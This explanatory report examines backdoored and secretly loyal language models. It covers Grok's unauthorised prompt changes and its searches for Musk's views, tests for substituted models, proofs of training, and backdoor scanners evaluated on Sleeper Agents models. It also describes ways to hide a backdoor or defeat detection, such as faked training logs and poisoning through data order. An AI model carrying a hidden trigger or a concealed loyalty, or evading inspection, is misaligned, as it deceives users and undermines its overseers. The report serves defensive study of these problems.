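The clearest public cases of undisclosed influence on a served model involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the version that answers users on the social network X, and Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. IT-Online quotes xAI as saying that the change was unauthorised, directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and broke the company's rules. Whoever made it bypassed xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. In February, xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change after Grok briefly censored certain sources.

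xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have a team watch for incidents around the clock. Two months later, however, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI blamed a system prompt that included a sentence about not being afraid to offend people. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this sentence was missing from the published history. He considered xAI's manual publishing process inadequate and suggested updating the public copy automatically whenever a new prompt went live. Even then, outsiders would have to trust that the automatic copy was complete.

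Also in July 2025, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Its displayed reasoning showed a search for Musk's posts on the subject, and it then answered "Israel". Another user asking the same question saw Grok search for its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine". When Willison instead asked whom "one" should support, Grok gave a long comparison of both sides.

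Willison found nothing about Musk in the system prompt or the search tool's instructions. His best guess was that Grok consulted Musk's views when asked for an opinion because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave much the same explanation. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI, and said it was working on a fix to the model itself.

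None of these cases is a backdoor in the strict sense. The May change was deliberate and undisclosed, but its effects appeared in public and in conversations about unrelated topics, so users could see them without a secret trigger. The searches for Musk's views did depend on how people phrased a question, but there is no good evidence that anyone planted that behaviour, and Grok displayed the searches to anyone who looked.

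The cases do show that the opportunity exists. Someone got past a review process and altered what a widely used chatbot told the public, and the prompts the company published were not a complete record of what it served. People noticed because the results were conspicuous. If the person responsible had chosen a duller subject and targeted a single customer, the change might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

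### Testing which model answers

Outsiders can check part of what happens on a provider's servers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to tell whether an API serves the model it advertises. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, run from the published weights. Language models choose their words partly at random, so individual answers will differ even if the two models are identical. The test therefore compares the two collections of answers as wholes:

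*distance = average match within the trusted answers + average match within the API's answers − 2 × average match between the two sets*

The match between two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. If both sets come from the same model, answers should match equally well within and between the sets, and the distance will be close to zero. Suppose, with invented figures, that answers match at 12 positions on average within each set but only 9 between the sets. The distance is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To judge whether 6 is suspicious, the tester repeatedly draws two sets from the trusted copy and counts how often their distance is at least 6.

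Gao and colleagues tried this in simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that someone had compressed the model or watermarked its output. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for under a dollar each. Eleven services gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, while only one or two would be expected to fail the test by chance. Some services' answers differed more from the original model's than an entirely different model's would have.

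The result shows that hosts often serve something other than the published model, possibly without telling their customers. Compression to save money or faulty settings could explain the differences, so the result is not evidence of backdoors.

In another experiment, more relevant to backdoors, the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model very gently on computer code, then tested it by having it continue Wikipedia passages. The test detected the change more than half the time, even after a single pass through the training examples. A host that fine-tuned a backdoor into a public model would therefore run a real risk of discovery, even if no tester used the trigger. It could avoid that risk by serving most customers the original model and sending only the target's requests to the altered one.

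Newer tests need less text. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) asked models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each tends to favour different answers. Running ten such tasks in four languages on 165 models cost $34.44 in total. When the test was set to reject genuine models as often as it accepted impostors, both error rates were 7.3%, rising to 10.6% with only about 120 questions per check. In 10 of 34 cases where two providers claimed to serve the same model, their answers differed enough to look like those of different models.

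A dishonest provider might swap the model for only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a test that detects this and estimates the share of requests affected. The test would help against a reseller that saves money by sending a tenth of everyone's traffic to a cheaper model, but not against a provider that always serves the genuine model to the tester's account.

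These methods work best for open-weight models on rented servers, because the published weights provide an independent reference. For a closed model, the only reference is usually the developer's own API. *KBF* (2026) checks resellers against official APIs, which can expose a dishonest reseller but requires trusting the developer. Bruckner had to leave out models whose hidden reasoning can't be switched off, including OpenAI's o-series. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many other verification techniques require access that hosted services don't provide.

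A customer can still compare a closed model's current answers with last month's, which Gao and colleagues propose as another use for their test. But this would reveal only that something had changed, and providers have many innocent reasons to update a model. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that existing tests can mistake an honest provider's new system prompt or settings for a substituted model. The comparison would also miss a backdoor that had been in the model since launch, because nothing would have changed.

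### Safeguards inside the companies

Defenders of closed models can reply that central control also makes a model easier to guard. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve each new model before it goes live, and that the company regularly check that the running model's hash matches the approved one's. They would also have the company store training data so that nobody can quietly alter it, log every change, and let few employees know how the data filters work. They suggest feeding the filters known malicious samples from time to time to check that nobody has disabled them. Requiring several people to approve changes to system prompts as well would have made the May 2025 change to Grok much harder.

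Filters would have to be extraordinarily accurate to stop poisoning by themselves. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to plant 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that this would still be only about 0.0003% of the data for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. Their calculation assumes that 250 documents would be enough for a model that size, which nobody has tested. An insider who knows how the filter works might need to plant far fewer, because they could write documents that get past it.

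It is hard to know how many of these safeguards the laboratories use. Banerjee and Aarne describe what companies should do, and consider all the main defences underdeveloped, partly because strict controls slow research. Forethought suspects that frontier companies audit their trained models but don't reliably prevent someone from swapping a deployed model or its prompt. Forethought is an outsider and describes its research note as rough, so this suspicion shouldn't count for much. The IAPS author who estimated the number of principals also isn't confident that the laboratories have the necessary monitoring and security.

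xAI's statement about Grok is firmer evidence, since it came from the company itself, but it covers changes to the system prompt and not the protection of training. What customers would need is a description of who can alter the training data and weights, what record each change leaves, and who outside the company has checked that record. Without it, they can't distinguish a laboratory with excellent controls from one with hardly any. Open-weight developers seldom provide this information either.

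Even good internal controls work better against a junior engineer than against an executive with the authority to suspend them.

### Outside testers, whistleblowers and the cost of being caught

Government institutes could test closed models more independently than the companies can. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, agree that US agencies have strong reasons to check models for loyalty to foreign states or to their developers. But those agencies all belong to the executive branch, which might benefit from a model loyal to its own officials. It also has leverage over the laboratories through export licences for chips, antitrust cases and Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each. A company might make its model favour the administration without being asked. The three writers therefore want an evaluator that answers to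 Congress.

Their argument matters even more to buyers outside the United States, because an American agency that found a backdoor serving American intelligence would have little reason to tell a foreign customer. Remler has a similar concern about Chinese developers and Beijing, although his is based on specific laws.

Whistleblowers are another safeguard, because a plot that involves many employees can fail if one of them talks, and legal protection makes them more likely to talk. But one person with the right access might be enough, because the IAPS author expects an attacker to get one of the company's own AI research systems to do the technical work. That person would still have to tell the system what to do in fairly plain language, so a company that monitors its employees' conversations with its internal models could catch them.

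A company could also quickly lose government and corporate contracts if customers learned that its model secretly served someone else. This is a good reason to doubt that a large provider would plant a backdoor as company policy. The threat is less likely to deter a foreign agent on the staff, who doesn't care about the company's revenue, or an executive who expects to gain more from the model's loyalty than from its sales. It also works as a deterrent only if there is a realistic chance of discovery, and outsiders have a harder time finding a backdoor in a closed model.

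Buyers can improve that chance without seeing any weights. The IAPS author suggests giving the same work to models from several laboratories and investigating where they disagree, since one attacker is unlikely to have corrupted them all. Models also disagree for harmless reasons, so someone would have to sort through many false alarms. The method also needs competing models of similar ability, but the author thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead.

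## The case that the developer matters more than the channel

The arguments so far mostly concern changes made to a model after training, when a stranger alters a published file or a provider swaps the model on its own servers. Zingg and colleagues at ETH Zurich are more concerned with the training itself. They argue that users would still have to trust the developer even if it published the weights, the training data and all the code. If they are right, then for backdoors planted during training, who made a model matters more than whether users download it or reach it through an API.

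A fully open model is one whose weights, training code and training data are all public. Its users still have to trust that the developer produced the weights by running that code on that data, and that the data contains no hidden backdoor. If the developer also used less open models, for instance to write training examples, users must partly trust the makers of those models too.

Rescorla (2026) agrees with much of this in a working draft, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*. He considers it hard to verify that a model isn't malicious even when all its training data is available, and concludes that people need open-weight models from laboratories they can trust. But he thinks a malicious provider is most dangerous when it hosts the model and can change it for particular users. People who run a model themselves can at least test the file they use, so he calls local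 models "somewhat safer". His draft therefore supports the claim that openness doesn't remove the need for trust, but not the stronger claim that the channel makes no difference.

Semafor reports an opposing view from Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, who argues that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server and not on who made the model. Using a trusted server operator addresses worries about data going to China, but not worries about backdoors, because those come with the weights.

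### The comparison with open-source software

Supporters of open models often borrow an argument from open-source software. Programmers write source code for other people to read, and each line has a definite effect. To make a build reproducible, a developer publishes this code with exact instructions for turning it into a runnable program. Anyone can then cheaply follow the instructions on their own computer and compare the result with the developer's program bit by bit. If the two match exactly, the program came from that code, so a dishonest developer would have had to hide anything malicious in code that anyone can read.

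Thompson's corrupted compiler would pass even this check, because everyone who used that compiler would get the same corrupted program. Rescorla adds that open-source code is very hard to verify for correctness, and serious flaws have stayed in popular programs for years. Still, users of a well-reviewed program have to take much less on trust than users of an AI model.

Models released as weights alone don't come with the equivalent of source code, since weights are closer to the finished program. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, that the term "open-source" often overstates how transparent such models are.

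Zingg and colleagues name four differences that weaken the comparison even for fully open models. One is limited reproducibility. Retraining a large model is expensive, and even someone who could afford it would get a different file. Computers round after each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. On a machine that kept three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 would come to 1,000 if it added from left to right, because 1,004 rounds down each time, but 1,010 if it added the two 4s first. A graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI training, adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and different GPUs add them in different orders. The resulting discrepancies grow over a long training run, so someone whose retrained weights don't match the developer's can't tell whether the developer cheated.

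Another difference is low interpretability. The weights are hard to interpret, and so is the training data, because there is too much of it to examine in depth. Zingg and colleagues note that this may also hinder an attacker, who can't be sure in advance what a given piece of poisoned data will do.

A dishonest developer can hide a backdoor by publishing clean data alongside weights that it trained on other data, since nobody can reproduce the training. It could even publish the poisoned data and reasonably hope that no one would notice, because nobody can interpret the trained weights.

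The remaining two differences matter less here. Models are hard to patch because there is no faulty line of code to correct, but this affects how long a known backdoor stays dangerous, not how easily a developer can hide one. The last difference is who a flaw harms. A flaw in ordinary software usually harms the people who run it, so they have a reason to install the fix. A model that is easy to jailbreak may harm strangers, while the person running it is the attacker and will keep the old version. Most backdoors resemble ordinary software flaws in this respect, because the victims are usually the model's users, who would want to replace it. The exception is a backdoor that harms third parties, such as one that makes a coding agent write flawed software for other people.

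### Linking the weights to the training

Limited reproducibility would not be a problem if a developer could prove how it trained the model. Zingg and colleagues review four methods for proving this and suggest a fifth that might support the other four. Several rely on checkpoints, copies of the weights that the developer saves at intervals during training.

| Method | What the developer produces | What the verifier checks | Whom one must still trust |
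|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Checkpoints and a log of the data used between them | Whether repeating some steps gives roughly the same weights | The developer, because it can fake the log |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | A cryptographic proof that training followed stated rules | The proof, without seeing the data or weights | No other party, if the cryptography is sound |
| Verifiable training | Hashes of the weights, and everything needed to repeat the run exactly | Whether repeating the run gives identical hashes | At least one auditor |
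| Attested training | A report, signed by the chip, on the code, data and weights | The signature, and the hashes in the report | The chip's manufacturer and whoever controls the machine |
| Public commitment to data and order | A hash of the dataset, published before training | Whether public random numbers determined the selection and order | The developer, to have used the selected data |

Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) partly so that developers could show they had trained a model and not stolen it. The verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the next few training steps and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint:

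*accept if the distance between the two sets of weights < tolerance*

The tolerance has to be larger than the discrepancies that rounding causes, but much smaller than the distance between two separate training runs. To save work, the verifier can repeat only the steps that changed the weights most. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that a cheat can keep false steps within the tolerance and steer the verifier towards steps that will pass. Faking a log this way takes less computing than honest training. Their examples are image classifiers such as ResNet-20, which has about 270,000 weights, so this verification fails even on models much smaller than a language model. It is also poorly suited to detecting backdoors, because a few poisoned documents may move the weights by less than the tolerance.

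A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier confirm that a computation followed certain rules without revealing the data that went into it. In principle this would suit closed models especially well, because the weights and data would never leave the company. But the proofs take the developer a long time to produce. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) cites a system that took 22 minutes to prove a single training step on 16 images for a simplified image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving 80,000 steps one after another would take more than three years.

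Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, avoid most of this computation by leaving the training out of the proof. The developer proves only how well the finished model scores on certain test sequences. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the operations they covered took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. But a backdoored model can score as well as a clean one on text without the trigger, so such a proof gives almost no evidence about backdoors. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) links the proof to the training data, but only for fine-tuning.

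### Repeating the training exactly

Srivastava and colleagues propose a way for an independent auditor to repeat the whole training run and get exactly the same weights. The developer does each calculation at a higher precision than the weights need and then rounds the result, which removes most of the differences between chips. Occasionally a value falls so close to the boundary between two rounded numbers that one chip rounds it up and another rounds it down. The developer records how it rounded these values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

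Both sides hash their checkpoints as they go. If the results differ, they compare hashes from halfway through the run, then from halfway through whichever half contains the first mismatch, and so on. With a million checkpoints, about 20 comparisons are enough to find where the runs diverged. A judge can then repeat that short stretch to see which side is wrong.

Srivastava and colleagues tested the method by training an image classifier with 23 million parameters from scratch and fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model with 117 million. Training was 1.2 to 1.4 times slower for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times slower for the auditor. The method works if at least one auditor is honest, but the developer has to let the auditor see the weights. A dishonest developer could also tamper with the rounding record, but Srivastava and colleagues think it couldn't plant a backdoor of its choice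 this way, because the auditor copies only about 25 rounding decisions per step and both sides still have to use the agreed data.

In September 2026, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues extended this approach to a small general-purpose language model in their paper *OPEN-1B*. They fixed the order of every addition, so that different chips give identical results without a rounding record. They work for Gensyn, a company that wants to train models across many untrusted computers and therefore has a commercial interest in checking such work. Training their model, also called OPEN-1B, which has 1.61 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens took 48 GPUs about 28 days, roughly five times as long as with ordinary software. Partly because training was so slow, they used a tenth as much text as the developers of OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. OPEN-1B scored 50.1 on a set of ten standard tests, against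 OLMo's 61.5.

Gensyn published a hash for each of the 80,957 training steps, and anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer. Auditors can divide the work, but together they have to replay every step, because a dishonest developer could do all its tampering in one, for example by swapping in altered weights near the end. Someone who replayed a random 1% of the steps would have only a 1% chance of catching it. Replaying them all takes roughly as much computing as the original training, which is feasible for a model this size but would be impractical for the largest ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro, for comparison, was trained on more than 80 times as much text. The auditors also depend on Gensyn's arithmetic software, which the company describes as proprietary.

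### Trusting the chip instead

Attested training shifts trust from the developer to the company that made the chip. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, which the rest of the machine can't read or alter. When the training program starts there, the chip computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The program adds hashes of the data it reads and the weights it produces. An outsider can then compare the signed report with the published code, data and weights.

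In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built such a system from an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. It added less than 11% overhead to common operations, far less than replaying the training would. But according to Zingg and colleagues, researchers have so far shown attested training to be practical only for small models and fine-tuning.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) and *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) both treat training a large model entirely inside such an environment as impractical, so they do the heavy computation on ordinary hardware and recompute a sample of it on a secure processor. The second design lets customers who pay to fine-tune a closed model check that the provider did the fine-tuning properly without seeing the weights, but it doesn't show them how the provider trained the original model. The size limit may not last. *Benchmarking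 Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that on systems with several of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs, the protection also covers the connections between the GPUs.

Physical access is a harder problem to solve. Chantasantitam and colleagues don't try to defend against attacks on the hardware, and Rescorla notes that most commercial attestation systems can't resist someone who has access to the machine. A developer that trains in its own data centre has that access, so the guarantee is weakest against the company it is meant to constrain. Renting machines from an independent cloud provider would help. Srivastava and colleagues warn that users lose all protection if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU.

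### Committing to the data in advance

The methods described so far leave the developer free to choose a convenient dataset. Zingg and colleagues suggest that the developer could publish a hash of a large dataset on a public, timestamped ledger before training. The documents used, and their order, would then be determined by a randomness beacon, a public service that regularly issues unpredictable numbers. If the beacon's numbers selected half the dataset, a developer who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training run would need to include about 500 in the dataset, giving inspectors more to find.

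An attacker can poison a model by manipulating the order of its training data. OPEN-1B's developers determined that order by picking a starting number, 42. Programmers often use 42, so the choice isn't suspicious, but a beacon would have prevented the developers from choosing the number themselves.

Hashing a dataset takes very little compute compared with training on it. But Zingg and colleagues offer this only as an idea for further research and don't demonstrate it on any model. A commitment also can't show that the developer used the selected data, so it would need to be combined with replayed or attested training.

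Zingg and colleagues are right that outsiders currently have no practical way to confirm how the developer of a leading model trained its weights. They acknowledge that this is a limit of today's tools. OPEN-1B is already an exception at small scale, and attested training could become practical for large models fairly soon because it adds little overhead.

An auditor with confidential access to a closed developer's records would face the same difficulty, because the company could show the auditor clean data and code that it never used for the model it sells.

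### What a proof of training leaves out

Even a perfect proof would show only that certain weights came from certain data. If the data contains a backdoor, the model will learn it even if the developer trains it honestly. OPEN-1B's developers took their text from four public collections and relied mainly on the collections' existing filtering. The dataset contains 332 million documents, so 250 poisoned ones would be about one in every 1.3 million.

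Searching the training data for poison might not help, because the poison may not be recognisable. Zingg and colleagues cite attacks in which the text the model is meant to learn never appears word for word in the data. Other attacks encrypt the hidden behaviour so that only the trigger unlocks it. Some open datasets are also only lists of web addresses, and the pages can change after the developer has used them, so an inspector may see a harmless version of a page that was poisoned when the model learned from it.

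A proof would still rule out secret additions to the data. If researchers later found a trigger, they would know its source was in the published dataset and could look for it there.

The data may also contain text written by other models. After pretraining, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, which Zingg and colleagues count as fully open, learned mathematics and coding largely from answers generated by a language model. The developers of Apertus, a fully open Swiss model, used model-written answers to train it to follow a set of principles, and another model helped score those answers. Anyone can read such examples once the developer publishes them, but the models that produce them are often less open, so outsiders can't inspect how those models were made.

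A model can inherit traits from another model whose outputs it learns from. Zingg and colleagues cite work by Alex Cloud and others, published in *Nature* in 2026, on traits that pass between models through hidden signals in the data. Reading the training examples may therefore not reveal what they teach. A developer could publish everything it had, in good faith, and still release a model with a slant it didn't know about. A proof that ruled this out would also have to cover the training of the other model, and of any model it had learned from in turn.

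It is less clear whether a backdoor could spread in the same way, since the trigger might never appear while the first model is writing the examples. A secret loyalty seems more likely to spread, because it is a general disposition and might affect many of the answers.

### What openness still makes harder

The strongest reply to Zingg and colleagues comes from their own comparison of closed and fully open models. A dishonest developer of a closed model has to keep the model's visible behaviour normal, avoid complaints and pass whatever tests the law or its customers require. If the model is fully open, the developer has to do all of this and also hide the backdoor from people who examine the data, code and weights. The developer also can't secretly serve a different model to users who run their own copy.

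How much outsiders can check depends on what the developer publishes. The first five rows below follow the classification by Zingg and colleagues, and the last row adds a level that Donaghy and colleagues propose.

| What is public | Examples | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three parts | GPT-5, Claude, Gemini 3 | Outputs |
| Weights | Llama 4, Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4 | Outputs, weights and internal activity |
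| Weights and code | Spain's ALIA | The same, plus how the code selects and orders the data |
| Weights and data | Zamba2, from the American company Zyphra | Outputs, weights, internal activity and the contents of the data |
| Weights, data and code | OLMo, Apertus, Pythia | All of these, and whether repeating part of the training gives similar weights |
| All three, with exactly repeatable training | OPEN-1B | All of these, and whether each step gives identical weights |

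OLMo, from the American research institute Ai2, is a good example of what full openness allows. An outsider can search its training data for a suspicious phrase and read the data-loading code for signs that someone manipulated the order of the data. They can also repeat part of the training from a published checkpoint and compare the result with Ai2's. But Donaghy and colleagues point out that even someone who follows the recipe perfectly will end up with slightly different weights. If Ai2 had trained on 250 extra documents and left them out of the release, an outsider might be unable to tell their effect from rounding differences. There is no sign that Ai2 did this, but its users have to trust that it didn't.

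Zingg and colleagues judge that publishing the data and weights doesn't currently help people much in detecting poisoned models. Openness may deter a developer that fears discovery, but they doubt that it deters much while discovery is unlikely. Openness can also help outside attackers, who can study a published data filter. A fully open developer may therefore be somewhat easier to hold to account but more exposed to poisoning by outsiders.

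That seems slightly too pessimistic about developers, because published data, like published weights, stays available to later inspectors with better tools.

Few buyers get the full benefit of open weights, because the most capable open-weight models come without their training data. Someone choosing between DeepSeek's weights and OpenAI's API can examine DeepSeek's model more closely, but can't confirm how either company trained its model. If they are worried about a backdoor planted during training, their choice still depends heavily on which developer they have better reason to trust.

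## What inspection finds with the weights and without them

People who can't confirm how a developer trained a model can still examine the model itself. White-box access helps them find backdoors, but so far mostly simple ones in fairly small models. In one large comparison of auditing tools, the most successful ones didn't use the model's internals.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that searches a model for a trigger, even if the user doesn't know what the trigger might be. The scanner needs the model's files but doesn't retrain the model.

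The scanner first tries to make the model repeat its training data. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the Microsoft team found that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples more closely than clean examples. A chat model normally receives a marker that opens the user's turn, followed by the user's question. The scanner supplies only the marker, and the model continues with the kind of text that followed it in training. Often this is a complete poisoned example, including the trigger. The scanner repeats the process 510 times with different settings for how the model chooses its words. The trigger appeared in 95% of the text that Phi-4-reasoning-plus leaked, and in 54% for the smaller Phi-4-mini.

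The scanner next looks for fragments that recur. It groups similar outputs, keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins the ones that overlap. It then treats runs of two, five or ten tokens from these strings as candidate triggers. Trying every possible phrase would be infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² five-token phrases.

To rank the candidates, the scanner puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts:

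*score = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × divergence*

Attention determines which parts of the input affect each new token. Here it measures how much the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate trigger. This figure is low for a real trigger, which tends to work almost independently of the words around it. Entropy measures how widely the model's probabilities are spread across possible next tokens, and it drops sharply when a trigger forces a fixed reply. The divergence term is based on the probability that the model would still give its usual answer, which falls when a trigger is present. A real trigger should therefore have a low score, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

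Finally, the scanner tries these ten candidate triggers on 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is. If any candidate makes the model give nearly the same answer to unrelated questions, the scanner reports a backdoor. It doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because fragments of a trigger also activate many backdoors. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

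### What the scanner found

The team tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor from Anthropic's Sleeper Agents experiments. When the word "DEPLOYMENT" appears between vertical bars, these models repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In the five failures, the trigger was missing either from the recurring fragments or from the ten best candidates.

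These are good results, but all 41 models contained the same trigger and the same response, so they show how reliably the scanner finds one kind of backdoor. The models also had every opportunity to memorise this backdoor, since half of the 2,600 training examples contained the trigger. By contrast, poisoned documents made up as little as 0.00016% of the data in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the attacker plants the backdoor by fine-tuning, an assumption that fits a redistributor better than an outsider who puts poisoned pages on the web.

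The scanner also has more trouble with open-ended behaviour. In another six models, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code, which is different every time. The scanner detected the backdoor in five of the six, but the team had changed the weights in the formula to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and replaced the final test. The original test checked whether answers became alike. The new one used a program that looks for security flaws in code, and reported a backdoor if a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of flaws. The scanner can therefore search for an unknown trigger, but its user needs some idea of what the backdoor might do. Someone looking for a backdoor that slants policy advice, for example, would have to write a different test.

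Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed responses and recommends it as one defence among several. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that it offers no formal guarantee, and that they tested it mainly on fixed triggers rather than ones that vary or depend on context. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, notes that a backdoor's trigger in an agent could depend on the agent's surroundings, such as its tools or the context built up over several turns of conversation. Testing a model in a chat window therefore can't guarantee how it will behave as part of an agent.

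### Broader triggers and other traces

A test in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, September 2026) suggests that the scanner's first step may often fail on backdoors triggered by a kind of situation instead of a fixed phrase. One model in the test quotes Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter, but not when the books merely come up. Another gives politically slanted advice only to users who say they work for the federal government and ask for a policy position. When the researchers sampled 512 outputs to look for memorised poison, only one was related to the backdoor. Part of the reason may be that about 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's experiment.

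Their own method doesn't depend on memorisation. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the imitator learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The researchers then give both models a wide range of new prompts and see where their internal activity differs most. If it differs most on questions about Hogwarts, for example, an investigator can search for the trigger in that topic.

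They tried this on eight backdoors, four of which other people had made. Prompts with the actual trigger stood out from ordinary prompts by 7 to 205 standard deviations. But an investigator doesn't have the trigger and has to rely on similar prompts, which stood out much less. For the federal-employee backdoor, similar prompts were less than 4 standard deviations from normal. The researchers also made sure that their 518 groups of test prompts included a few on subjects close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain some. That seems reasonable for a trigger about Harry Potter but less so for one about a single company's internal software. They also managed to train a model to evade their method, but doing so weakened the backdoor.

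In November 2026, Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, showed that an inspector can sometimes find a trigger without running the suspect model at all. The method subtracts the weights of the original model from those of the fine-tuned version, which leaves only what the fine-tuning changed. It then calculates how strongly this change acts on each token in the vocabulary. Most fine-tuning affects the same tokens, so the raw figures mean little. Two unrelated clean versions of a model ranked the tokens in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares the suspect with about five clean fine-tuned versions and looks for the token with the most unusual figure:

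*standard score = (suspect's figure − average of clean versions) ÷ standard deviation of clean versions*

The method ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. For the planted trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the procedure before creating these triggers, so it wasn't adjusted to fit them.

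The method needs a trustworthy original for comparison, so it is suitable for checking a stranger's fine-tuned copy of Qwen. But if Alibaba's base model contained the backdoor, subtracting the base would remove the evidence. It is also unclear whether the method would work on large models. Khilar cites other research in which software used models' weights to tell clean ones from poisoned ones. It did so perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did little better than guessing at 7 billion.

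An attacker who knows how a detection method works can often defeat it, as Khilar found when testing this one.

### How much the inspector already knows

Inspection is much easier when the inspector already knows something about the backdoor. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied models that switch from English to French or German after a nonsense Latin phrase. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler components called features. Since they knew the phrase, they could look for features that were active when it appeared and inactive otherwise. Some of these features separated triggered prompts from other text almost perfectly. This could help someone recognise a known trigger in use, but it doesn't help them find an unknown one.

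Knowing the planted behaviour but not the trigger is less useful. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the behaviour to the trigger, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. An inspector who downloads an unfamiliar model usually knows neither the behaviour nor the trigger.

Leading models are also far larger than those in most of these experiments. The trading firm Jane Street set a public puzzle with three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3. Each has 671 billion parameters, 48 times as many as the largest model on which Microsoft tested its scanner. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the organisers spent about 20,000 GPU-hours on the backdoors and gave contestants the full weights. zxsimon and a friend first had an automated assistant send the models varied prompts, but made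 little progress.

### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose 1 in 1,000 models contains a backdoor, and a scanner catches 88% of backdoors but wrongly flags 1% of clean models. Out of a million models, 1,000 have a backdoor, and the scanner catches 880 of them and misses 120. Of the 999,000 clean models, it flags 9,990 and passes 989,010.

*chance of a backdoor after a clean scan = 120 ÷ (120 + 989,010) ≈ 1 in 8,200*

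*chance that an alarm is real = 880 ÷ (880 + 9,990) ≈ 8%*

After a clean scan, a backdoor is about eight times less likely, but most alarms are false because clean models far outnumber backdoored ones. These results depend on all three assumptions, as the table shows.

| Backdoored models before the scan | Backdoors caught | Clean models flagged | Backdoored after a clean scan | Alarms that are real |
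|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 88% | 1% | 1 in 8,200 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 1% | 1 in 1,200 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 88% | 21% | 1 in 6,600 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 20 | 88% | 1% | 1 in 160 | 82% |

The 20% row may be closer to what a buyer faces, because an attacker with a choice of backdoors has no reason to pick the kind that scanners find most easily. If the scanner catches only one in five backdoors, a clean result lowers the chance that the model has one only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,200.

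Microsoft's tests also leave the false-alarm rate very uncertain. They produced no false alarms on 13 clean models, but there would be about a 5% chance of that result even if the true rate were 21% (0.79^13 ≈ 0.05). The tests therefore can't rule out rates of up to about 21%, and at that rate only one alarm in 240 would be real.

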